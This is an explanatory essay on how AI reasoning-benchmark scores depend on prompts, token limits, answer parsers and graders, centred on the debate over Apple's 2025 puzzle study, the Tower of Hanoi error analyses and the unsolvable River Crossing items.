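# Do failures on reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, or the test around it?

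## What a reasoning benchmark score depends on

A reasoning benchmark is a set of problems and a scoring rule that researchers use to measure how well an AI model solves puzzles, makes plans or draws conclusions from stated facts. These models are large language models, programs that produce text one token (a short word or part of one) at a time. Many newer ones are reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of working before they answer. The public usually sees a model's result as a single number, the percentage of problems it solved.

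People disagree about what a low score means. In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to near zero once puzzles passed a certain size. Critics soon replied that the test itself had caused much of the drop. Similar arguments have followed over reworded problems, mathematics questions, coding tasks and, in 2026, small interactive games. To judge any of them, a reader needs to know how a score is produced.

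### One item on its way to a score

Suppose a benchmark has twenty problems, or items. Each item shows five numbered boxes in a row, out of order, and asks for a list of swaps between neighbours that puts them in order. For the row 3 1 5 2 4, a correct answer is to swap the boxes in places 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 2 and 3, then 4 and 5. A model that can work out a correct list for every item may well score 0 instead of the 100 it should get.

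The item reaches the model through the harness, which is all the software around a model in a test: prompt, memory, tools, retries and stopping rule. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) treat each of these as a choice made in building the test, and conclude that the model and harness jointly produce every score. Suppose the prompt in the box test asks for pairs such as "1-2" but doesn't say whether the numbers stand for places in the row or labels on the boxes. The model uses labels and writes 3-1, 5-2, 3-2, 5-4, which is correct on that reading. The grader treats the numbers as places and marks the first move illegal because places 3 and 1 are not neighbours. If the same thing happens on the other nineteen items, the score is 0, when one more sentence in the prompt would have made it 100.

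The score also depends on the token budget, which is the most tokens a model may write in one attempt, including its working. If the model needs about 900 tokens to reach its list and the budget is 800, truncation (cutting off the output at the limit) ends every attempt before the answer appears. The test then records a blank, just as it would for a model that could not start the problem.

The answer parser, the code that finds the final answer in the output, can lower a score just as much. For example, it may search for a line that begins with "Answer:" and miss a list that the model put under "Moves:". *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 21.1% required specific output formats, which can themselves be hard for models to follow.

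Then the grader, meaning the rule, program or model that awards credit, compares the answer with a standard. The row 3 1 5 2 4 has more than one shortest solution, because the last two swaps work in either order. A grader that simulates the swaps accepts both orders, but one that requires an exact match with a single stored key can reject every answer from a model that habitually writes 4-5 before 2-3. The same output then scores 0 instead of 100. Bean and colleagues found exact matching in 81.3% of the benchmarks and as the only metric in 40.7%. Exact matching does little harm when the answer is a single number.

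The last step is to average the grades, which discards the reasons for the failures. Twenty truncated answers score 0, as do twenty foolish ones. If a weaker model gets one swap in four wrong on every item, it scores 0 under all-or-nothing grading but 75 with credit for each correct swap. Chance also affects the score, especially with only twenty items, yet only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

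### Failed, unreliable, unable

Reports of failure tend to treat three different claims as one: that the model failed this test, that it is unreliable at this kind of task, and that it lacks the ability being tested.

To say that a model failed a test, we need to know only that the items have solutions, the answer key is right, and the parser found the model's answer. In the box example, even these conditions are in doubt.

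Test failures show that a model is unreliable at a kind of task only if the test's items, wordings and conditions fairly represent that kind of task, and there are enough attempts to distinguish a tendency from bad luck. Bean and colleagues found that 27.0% of benchmarks relied at least partly on whatever items were easy to obtain. They give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so AIME scores do not predict performance with larger numbers.

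*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) provides better evidence of unreliability by testing models on two versions of each problem. A program generates lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", covering 4 to 1,024 people, and asks whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other. The second version rewords some statements ("Bob is behind Amy") and reshuffles the lists, which leaves the answer unchanged. With 1,024 people, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered 77.5% of the original versions correctly, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of the pairs. This is good evidence that the model is unreliable at long lists. Jiang and Zhai do not claim more than that, because the paired answers cannot show whether the model drew a wrong inference, missed the relevant statement or had trouble with the wording.

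A failure shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model would still fail with everything else put right. The same study shows how easily a model can fail for other reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 77.1% on the original wording, averaged over all sizes up to 1,024 people, when it wrote no working, and 99.9% at its highest effort setting. The lower score therefore didn't reflect a missing ability, at least over that range. With 2,048 people, the model still failed some problems at the highest setting, scoring 94.0% on the original version and 65.0% on the reworded one. Truncation didn't cause these failures, but Jiang and Zhai had also changed how they presented the problems at that size, so length may not be the only cause.

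### Competence and performance

Linguists distinguished failing at a task from being unable to do it long before AI researchers did. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Noam Chomsky called a speaker's knowledge of a language "competence" and the use of it in particular situations "performance". Performance would directly reflect competence only in an idealised speaker, free of memory limits, distraction and slips. Chomsky's examples include sentences that the rules of English permit but hardly anyone can follow by ear, such as one that opens "the man who the boy who the students recognized pointed out". It is hard to follow because the listener must hold each unfinished clause in memory while another opens inside it.

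In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to machines, using research on infants and animals. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support, as though surprised. They have some grasp of falling, but their poor motor control hides it. Firestone argues for similarly careful, "species-fair" comparisons between humans and machines, and draws three guidelines from experiments on image recognition.

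One guideline is to give machines human limits. Tiny changes to a picture can make a network call a cat a dog while people see no difference. When researchers placed a model of the human retina in front of the network, the changes that still fooled it looked doglike to people too. Another guideline is to give people the machine's limits. Networks must choose from a fixed list of labels, which helps explain why they confidently label some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the machine more often than chance. The remaining guideline is to fit the task to each participant. People's ability to recognize a patch cut from a photograph drops abruptly when the patch gets slightly too small. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but the experimenters had selected the patches for people. With patches selected for networks, the networks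 showed the same abrupt drop.

Fair testing can also confirm a failure. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs but never acquired the syntax. Firestone's machine example is judging whether two shapes are the same. Nine image-recognition networks performed at or near chance on this task, and on one such problem that people learn from six examples, the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Neither visual acuity nor a restricted list of answers explains these failures. The networks date from the late 2010s and are quite unlike today's language models, so the case matters here for its method, which is to identify a suspected obstacle, remove it, and test again.

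### Auxiliary demands

In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) redefine performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. With these definitions, the distinction can apply to language models even if, as some readers will object, they have no "knowledge" for performance to hide. Millière and Rathkopf criticise AI researchers for doubting that success shows competence while accepting that failure shows a lack of it.

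Millière and Rathkopf sort the things that can spoil performance into at least three kinds. The most familiar is the auxiliary demand. They count a task requirement as auxiliary if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. For example, Hu and Frank tested whether models track English grammar in two ways. They asked the model which of two sentences was better, such as "every child has studied" or "every child have studied", and had it reply 1 or 2. They also compared the probabilities the model assigned to the two sentences, which often gave better results. Answering the question required the model to judge grammar explicitly, which was an extra task.

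A score also depends on how much computation the model can use. The same model may fail a problem with a short stretch of working and solve it with a longer one, as a student may fail at mental arithmetic but succeed with pen and paper. Interference inside the model can also lower a score. Researchers who trained small networks on clock arithmetic found that the networks had already formed a general method for addition while memorised answers still interfered with it. Test results stayed poor until further training removed the memorised answers.

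Unequal test conditions can also skew comparisons between models and people. In one study, people outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When Lampinen added a few worked examples to the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

All this is open to abuse, since no test is ideal and a defender can always blame the conditions. Firestone's method offers some protection because it requires the defender to name the condition at fault and try changing it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) also questions whether critics are being consistent if they ignore human slips when crediting people with a competence but demand near-perfect accuracy before crediting a model with it. On the paper's account, critics should either discount some of a model's errors in the same way or count the human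 errors too.

High scores deserve as much suspicion as low ones. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of a student who cheats and a system that "adds" by looking up answers in a giant table of memorised sums. In an experiment cited by Jiang and Zhai, GPT-3.5 scored higher on two tests of logical reasoning when the prompt told it to avoid logical reasoning. Jiang and Zhai's own task also has a shortcut. The person at the front of the line appears in only one statement, and that statement is enough to answer the question, so even a score of 99.9% does not prove that a model followed the chain. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) names two opposite errors: anthropomorphism, which reads human traits into a model's output too readily, and anthropodenial, a term from the primatologist Frans de Waal, which dismisses a capacity because it does not appear in a recognisably human way.

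### What "reasoning" means in these disputes

Whether a demand is auxiliary depends on which ability the test is meant to measure. Keeping one's place in a list of a thousand moves is auxiliary to devising a plan, but it is most of what carrying the plan through to the end requires. Several of the disputes depend on this distinction.

Some researchers use "reasoning" to mean only finding a solution that nobody has supplied, while others also include carrying out a known procedure without error. Shojaee and colleagues count both, and they treat a model's failure to do better when given an algorithm as a weakness in following logical steps. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply to their paper whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, calls for tests that separate understanding an algorithm from typing out its moves. *The Illusion of Diminishing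 Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) refers to carrying out a procedure as "execution" and argues that when models fail at longer versions of simple tasks, the cause is faulty execution rather than an inability to reason.

Small differences in accuracy per step become large ones over a long task. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and errors are independent, it completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step it gets through a hundred steps 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so 90% of the time. Real errors are not quite independent. Sinha and colleagues found that models make more mistakes when their earlier mistakes are still in their context, though writing out their working reduces the effect. Whether executing steps correctly counts as reasoning is a choice of definition, and it may not matter to a user who needs the thousandth step to be right.

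A third sense of reasoning is learning the rules of an unfamiliar setting. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, gives the player no instructions or stated goal, so the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. This differs from applying known rules, as a comparison in *DiG-bench* (2026), another collection of games, illustrates. In one game, Google's Gemini beat seven of eight levels with the rules in its prompt and two of eight without them. One run of each kind on one game is too little to measure the gap, but it shows that a model that scores low on a game without instructions may still be able to apply the rules once it knows them.

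### Construct validity and elicitation

Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures the ability it is named for. The ability is called a "construct" because, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, it can't be measured directly the way height can. Evidence of validity has to come from patterns in test scores. Scores on several mathematics benchmarks should rise and fall together (convergent validity) and track one another more closely than they track scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). Bean and colleagues found that 78.2% of benchmarks defined what they were meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the test was valid. Even GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems that they judge generally valid, mixes reading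 comprehension and arithmetic with logic. Its makers gave their own model a calculator, and Bean and colleagues suggest building one into the benchmark so that scores don't vary with each tester's set-up.

Elicitation is the search for conditions under which a model performs best, such as a larger token budget, clearer instructions, examples, tools, or more attempts. A claim that a model can't do a task is only as strong as the search for conditions under which it would succeed. That search has no natural end, and it can go too far, since a prompt that contains half the solution leaves the model only the other half to find. Repeated attempts avoid that problem because they add no hints. Bean and colleagues describe an evaluation by Phuong and colleagues in which the highest scores came from outputs that the models seldom produced, so the models could do the tasks but didn't on a typical attempt.

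## Tower of Hanoi: long answers and all-or-nothing grading

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, arranged by size with the largest at the bottom. The player moves the stack to the third peg one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest way to move N disks is to move the top N − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, then move the N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks take 2^N − 1 moves, or 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

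Much of the argument over Apple's 2025 study concerns the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues wanted problems that they could make harder in small steps. They distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks because the questions may have been in a model's training data. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although human contestants did better. The study used four puzzles: the Tower of Hanoi; Checker Jumping, in which red and blue pieces in a row swap sides by sliding and jumping; Blocks World, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order; and River Crossing, in which pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may stay with whom. In the first version of the paper, the largest River Crossing puzzles had no solution.

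They compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same companies, testing Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and DeepSeek's R1 against its V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller model trained on R1's outputs. Every model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, without tools. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write at most 64,000 tokens per attempt, including their reasoning.

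Models had to list every move as three numbers: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. A simulator then ran the moves. An attempt failed if any move was illegal or if the final position was not the goal. A solution did not have to be the shortest possible to pass.

Shojaee and colleagues found three regimes across the four puzzles. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium puzzles, and both kinds of model fell to zero accuracy on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking was close to perfect at five disks, but the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight. R1 solved 18.2% of its eight-disk attempts and almost none at nine.

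Two further findings made the paper famous. The reasoning models wrote more working as the puzzles grew, until about the point of collapse, and then wrote less despite having plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest in o3-mini and milder in Claude. The team also used the simulator to check every candidate solution in Claude's working. On small puzzles, Claude often found the right answer early and then tried wrong ones. From eight disks up, almost no candidate was correct at any stage, so the failure did not come from miscopying a correct answer from the working.

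### Did the models run out of room?

Critics first blamed the collapse on the token limit. Each move takes about 10 tokens to write, so eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, or 4% of the limit, and nine need about 5,110. Twelve disks need about 41,000, which still fits, but thirteen need about 82,000, which exceeds the limit. The limit therefore makes thirteen disks impossible regardless of the model's ability, but it cannot explain a collapse at eight or nine.

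The working counts towards the limit too, and the prompt told models to write out the complete list of moves whenever they considered a solution. The limit left room for 25 copies of the list at eight disks but not for two at twelve, so it is more likely to have affected results at the top of the range than those around the collapse. Shojaee and colleagues partly addressed this in their revised paper by dropping all sizes above twelve disks. They also found that the first mistake in a list typically came around move 40 or 50 at eight disks and around move 100 of 1,023 at ten, whereas a model that runs out of room should go wrong at the end of its list.

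Lawsen (2025), the best-known critic, corrects his own arithmetic on this point in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a revised version of the reply that Claude Opus largely wrote. The earlier version assumed that a model repeats the whole list so far after every move, which costs 10 × (1 + 2 + … + M) tokens, or roughly 5M², for M moves. Seven disks would then need about 81,000 tokens, which would have put the limit exactly where the models collapsed. Readers pointed out that models do not do this. Assuming the list is written once, Lawsen now puts the ceiling at 12 or 13 disks and concedes that the models collapse well before reaching it.

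The revised reply instead claims that models choose to stop. Its evidence is an output from a replication posted on Twitter, in which a model gave part of the list, then wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". On this view, a model misjudges how much room it has, and the grader records a decision about length as a failure to reason. That would fit the drop in working near the collapse. It does not fit wrong moves at move 40, because a list that stops early is correct as far as it goes. A count of the failed lists that were legal but unfinished would settle the matter, but Shojaee and colleagues report the position of the first wrong move instead.

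### Asking for a program instead

Lawsen also ran a small experiment with 15 disks, asking models for a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution. Writing out the solution itself would take 32,767 moves and about 330,000 tokens, five times Apple's limit. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 all wrote the function in under 5,000 tokens, with what Lawsen describes as very high accuracy. Lawsen doesn't give the number of trials and admits that the budget allowed too few for a strong statistical result.

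Even if the result holds, the program probably does not test the same ability as the list. The program encodes the pattern from the start of this section, and it is no longer for 15 disks than for three. A model that makes a mistake every 50 moves and a model that makes one every million would both pass. The program is also a standard classroom exercise, so a model may remember it.

The experiment does show that the models didn't fail because they lacked a method. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple think that solutions to these puzzles are probably in the training data, which is one reason they don't allow tools. They compare their test to an exam in which students must integrate by hand because the teacher, who already knows the answer, wants to see their work. But if a model remembers the method for the Tower of Hanoi, neither test measures whether it can discover one. A list of moves measures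 whether the model can carry out the method for hundreds of moves in a row without a mistake. The Lua test is therefore fairer if reasoning means only finding a solution, but it leaves out the disputed part if reasoning includes carrying the solution out.

### How small errors compound

The simplest account of the collapse needs no breakdown of any kind. It is enough that independent errors compound, so that an accuracy of p per move gives a chance of p^L over L moves. In the Tower of Hanoi L is 2^N − 1, so each extra disk squares the chance of success and multiplies it by p once more. A per-move accuracy of 99.73% gives these figures:

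| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 92% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 71% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 50% |
| 9 | 511 | 5,110 | 25% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | under 0.01% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | under 0.01% |

This imaginary model is as capable at ten disks as at five. Its accuracy appears to drop suddenly because the graph's horizontal axis counts disks, each added disk doubles the number of moves, and a single wrong move fails the whole answer. The small number of attempts can make the drop look even sharper. A model with a true success rate of 6% will fail all 25 attempts about one time in five, and the graph will then show zero.

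The same formula also gives the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate. Sinha and colleagues derive this length as ln(s)/ln(p), where s is the success rate. For p = 0.9973 and s = 50%, it is about 256 moves. Halving the error rate doubles that length, which would be a large gain in most jobs but allows only one more disk in the Tower of Hanoi. A 50% chance of solving 20 disks would require an error rate of about one in 1.5 million.

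So the shape of the curve alone does not show that reasoning stops at a threshold. But the formula may still be wrong, and several of Apple's own results count against it. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed earlier on bigger puzzles. It got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. If the error rate per move were constant, the number of disks would not affect how far a model gets before its first error. The comparison is stronger because the shortest solution for twelve disks begins with the entire 1,023-move solution for ten, so a model on the shortest route would write the same moves, with the same numbers, in both cases.

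The positions of the first mistakes also suggest that the error rate per move rises as the stated puzzle gets bigger. The first mistake typically comes around move 45, which implies an error rate of roughly 2% per move. A model with that rate would solve the seven-disk puzzle about 8% of the time, but the reasoning models solved more than half of the Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took about a hundred moves. The rise may be connected with the drop in working, since a model that writes less working has less to check its moves against, but that is only a guess.

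The error rate also depends on the puzzle. Models that made a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi failed at Checker Jumping with four pieces on each side, which takes only 24 moves. The next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows a fixed pattern, but in Checker Jumping a legal move can lead to a dead end.

Shojaee and colleagues tested whether random token selection caused the collapse. A language model normally picks each token at random, favoring the more probable ones, so a long list gives it many chances to pick an unlikely, wrong token. They ran R1 at "temperature zero", a setting that always takes the most likely token. R1 still collapsed, and in the Tower of Hanoi it did so slightly sooner, at eight disks instead of nine. This rules out random selection as the main cause, though the evidence is thinner than the number of runs suggests, because there is only one Tower of Hanoi puzzle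 of each size and repeated attempts at temperature zero should be nearly identical.

### Two readings of one result

In the experiment that bears most directly on reasoning, Shojaee and colleagues put the solving algorithm in the prompt. They expected this to help, since finding a method should be harder than following one, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They concluded that the models are weak at following logical steps and at checking their own work. Critics suggested that supplying the Tower of Hanoi algorithm added nothing because the models already knew it, so the team repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping and got the same result.

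That second experiment is a weaker control than it appears. The Checker Jumping algorithm in the prompt is a search procedure that tries each possible move, continues from there, and backs up at dead ends. It doesn't specify which move to make, and carrying it out by hand can take many more steps than the solution contains. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, but it is recursive, so a model that follows it literally has to keep track of up to N unfinished instructions at once.

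Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, interpreted the same kind of result differently. Every puzzle had ten disks, and they asked for only the first c moves, which separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. They numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would be useless. They also supplied a simpler rule for choosing which disk to move, based on the position of the last 1 in the move number written in binary. Move 4 is 100 in binary, where the last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and R1 all did well for small c, but their performance collapsed as c grew.

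Raju and Netrapalli's explanation concerns attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Only a few of those tokens matter at each step, but the model also gives a little weight to the others. In a long text full of similar tokens, these small errors add up, and once the total passes a threshold, the model writes a wrong token. Errors at different steps are correlated because they share a cause, and Raju and Netrapalli report that the formula that assumes independent errors fits their data poorly.

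Their replacement formula has two parameters, a noise rate r and a number q that counts the plausible ways a token can go wrong. When q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). If r is set so that the model succeeds half the time at 255 moves, the formula gives 94% at 127 moves, 16% at 511 and 4% at 1,023, compared with 71%, 25% and 6% for independent errors. Accuracy stays high for longer and then drops more steeply, which looks more like a collapse even though no new kind of error appears where it drops.

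They tested the formula on eight tasks, including list reversal and several kinds of arithmetic, with about 200,000 prompts, and it fitted well in nearly every case. They take the good fit on the Tower of Hanoi as evidence against a failure of reasoning. That seems premature, because many mechanisms produce a curve that starts flat and then falls, and they acknowledge that a different assumption about how errors grow fits about equally well. Their experiment with labelled digits is better evidence. If the errors come from attention straying to the wrong digit, labelling the digits should help. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying, so that each digit was labelled with a power of x, and its accuracy rose above that of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt. But this experiment tested multiplication, and nobody has yet shown that labels improve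 accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi.

Both camps find that a model given the method can't reliably carry out several hundred moves. Apple's researchers count that as a failure to reason, while Raju and Netrapalli count it as noise. The difference matters in practice because shorter texts should help if noise builds up over a long text, but models that can't follow a rule should do badly even on single moves.

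### Long tasks with the planning taken out

Sinha and colleagues built a task that doesn't require a model to plan or to recall anything from training. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn names a word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tried got the first turn right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without writing out their working, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

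To find out why, the team rewrote the history that the model could see. When the history contained only correct totals, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the team planted more wrong totals in the history. These errors also lowered the accuracy of bigger models, but not of reasoning models.

This finding explains less about the Tower of Hanoi results than it might seem to. Under Apple's grading, an attempt fails at the first wrong move, so it doesn't matter whether that move leads to others. Earlier mistakes could matter only if they occurred in the model's reasoning before its answer, and the collapse Apple reported was in reasoning models, the kind that Sinha and colleagues found to be resistant to the effect of earlier mistakes.

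Their results on written working are more relevant. DeepSeek-V3 could not manage four additions in a single turn when it had to answer at once, while R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100, measured at a 50% success rate. Solving Tower of Hanoi with eleven disks takes 2,047 moves, but a move is not an addition, so these results don't show that GPT-5 could do it. Still, the length a model can manage varies widely between models released within about a year of each other, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit on reasoning models as a class.

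### Solving the puzzle in pieces

If long answers cause the failures, an evaluator can ask for short ones. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time. Each request showed the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves, and the next request continued from the resulting position. They ran ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks.

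This is strong evidence against the claim that models stop to save space, since no single answer was long enough to be worth cutting short. Tokens per request also rose with puzzle size and then dropped past the point of failure, much as Apple had found. If models wrote less only because the answer would be long, that drop should not have occurred here.

The experiment is weaker evidence against the explanation that errors accumulate. All 255 moves still had to be right across all the requests, so the chance of a correct solution is still p^L. With each new request, the model also had to work out how far the solution had got from the positions of the disks alone. There were also only ten attempts, and a model that fails all ten may still have a true success rate of up to about 26%.

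Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also had two copies of the model take turns, with a shared record of the moves so far. The pair did worse, and had trouble with as few as four disks. In most trials they made no illegal moves, but moved disks back and forth indefinitely without getting closer to the goal. They were no longer following a plan, which is a different failure from a slip in a long list of moves, and formulas based on error rates per move don't describe it well.

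Models did much better when researchers split the puzzle into single moves and corrected errors along the way. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They used OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini, a small non-reasoning model. Each call gave it the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The harness repeated the call until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because such replies were more often wrong in early trials.

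Voting can take a small model this far because it makes errors on individual moves much rarer. Suppose the model votes on each move until one answer leads by k votes. If each vote is correct with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the correct answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). The imaginary model from the table is right on 99.73% of moves and has a 6% chance of solving ten disks perfectly. With a required lead of three votes, it would choose the wrong move only about once in 50 million decisions, and its chance of a perfect solution at 20 disks would be 98%.

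This works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs over 10,000 random moves, Meyerson and colleagues found no move that gpt-4.1-mini got wrong both times. In the full run, a few moves were harder to settle, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. They also found that when each call was given only one position, the error rate per move stayed about the same as they added disks. Claude, by contrast, had failed earlier in the twelve-disk puzzle than in the ten-disk one.

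The million-move run is hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't follow the rule, because a model much weaker than those in Apple's study followed it a million times. But the harness supplied the method, kept track of the model's place, discarded the history and caught the errors. We can therefore learn little from the run about what a model can do by itself in one long answer, which is what Apple set out to measure.

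### Where the errors fall

Voting helps less in Checker Jumping than in the Tower of Hanoi. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026), who both list Apple among their affiliations, put an optimal strategy in the prompt for both puzzles and asked for one move per call. In the Tower of Hanoi, the errors of OpenAI's o4-mini were spread evenly across moves. Its error rate never exceeded 8% on any move with up to twelve disks, and most errors were wrong choices of move. In Checker Jumping, the model made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few. Taking more votes on those moves makes a wrong result more likely, because most of the votes are wrong.

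Those hard moves do not look hard to a person. The model usually chose the correct move and then wrote down the resulting board incorrectly. Where a long run of red pieces should have grown by one, o4-mini tended to leave a piece out. GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé connect this with language models' known difficulty copying long strings of identical symbols. They suggest giving each piece its own number, like the disks in the Tower of Hanoi, but did not try it. If they are right, much of this failure comes from the notation. The explanation does not directly apply to Apple's results, since Apple asked for moves, not boards.

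Their own remedy was to ask for eight moves ahead instead of one, from both the current position and the one before it, and to use those forecasts as votes whenever single-move answers disagreed. With eleven pieces a side, o4-mini solved the puzzle 14% of the time with single moves, 76% with voting and 100% with the forecasts. With twelve, the figures were 0%, 16% and 56%. With fifteen, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right half the time when the call began at that move, and every time when it began two moves earlier. Some surrounding context evidently helps, so cutting a task into the smallest possible steps can add one source of error even as it removes another.

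The hard moves also mostly differed from model to model. If certain positions were difficult in themselves, we would expect different models to have trouble with the same ones.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

Models released since Apple's study do better on these puzzles but still collapse. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested six models on nine puzzles at rising levels of difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, all six solved the first two levels, and the weaker ones began to fail at the third. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 had not collapsed at the fourth. GPT-5 Pro did collapse there, yet it outlasted the others in Checker Jumping and on formal logic problems, where it had a perfect record up to the sixth level. A single limit on reasoning is unlikely to produce such uneven results.

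Utsho and colleagues read the abrupt drops as a sign of brittle shortcuts, arguing that a model with a real algorithm should get worse gradually. But their own formula predicts an abrupt drop even for a model that applies the right algorithm with a small, steady error rate, because it puts the chance of solving the Tower of Hanoi at roughly p^L, and L doubles with every disk.

They also recorded a "collapse" whenever a model failed to produce a complete, readable solution within its token budget, and they kept that budget fixed as the puzzles grew. Their scoring therefore does not distinguish a model that ran out of tokens from one that made a reasoning error. The six models are not among the strongest at the end of 2026, so the difficulty levels at which these models failed do not show the limits of current ones.

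## River Crossing: impossible puzzles and wrong answer keys

Every Tower of Hanoi puzzle has a solution, so the dispute there is about why models fail to find it. In River Crossing, another of the four puzzles in Apple's 2025 study, some items had no solution.

In Apple's version, several actors and their agents, one per actor, have to cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too, because the agents worry that rivals will poach their clients. The rule holds on both banks and in the boat, and the boat can't cross empty. Efimova (2018), in *River Crossing Problems*, traces the puzzle to a collection by the scholar Alcuin from about the year 800. A nineteenth-century version has missionaries and cannibals instead of pairs, and Efimova proves that a solution to either version can be turned into a solution to the other.

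### Why six pairs cannot cross in a boat for three

The safety rule allows very few positions. If any agent is on a bank, the agent of every actor on that bank must be there too. So when there are agents on both banks, each bank holds only complete actor-agent pairs. The crossing must pass through such a position unless the boat can hold all the agents at once.

With a boat that holds three, progress stops there. A crossing from one position of complete pairs to another can carry only one pair, because two pairs make four people. One pair crosses and one pair returns, leaving as many pairs on each bank as before. *Variations on the Missionaries and Cannibals Problem* (Spahn and Zeilberger, 2022) describes the same standstill for missionaries and cannibals.

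The puzzle can therefore be solved only if enough people cross just before and just after the standstill. Before it, all the agents are on the near bank. At most three can cross together, joining three actors already on the far side to make three pairs. One pair has to bring the boat back, which leaves two pairs there. All the agents now on the near bank must then leave in one trip, so there can be at most three of them. Two pairs on the far side and three on the near side make five, so the puzzle can't be solved with six.

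By the same argument, a boat that holds two people can get at most three pairs across. A boat that holds four can get any number across, because two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back.

### What Apple changed

Shojaee and colleagues used a two-person boat for puzzles with two or three pairs and a three-person boat for larger ones. The first version of their paper included puzzles with more than five pairs, which are impossible with a three-person boat, and scored the models as failing. Lawsen pointed out the mistake. A perfect solver would have scored zero on those puzzles, so that part of the graph contains no information about the models.

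Lawsen also claims that models received zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles had no solution. That may have happened, but Lawsen gives no example. Apple's test couldn't have given credit for such an answer, because the prompt required a list of boat moves and Shojaee and colleagues filtered out responses that didn't follow the requested format. A proof of impossibility would have been marked wrong or excluded from the sample, while an illegal crossing would have counted as an ordinary failure. Unsolvable puzzles can be good test items, but only if the grader accepts "no solution" as an answer.

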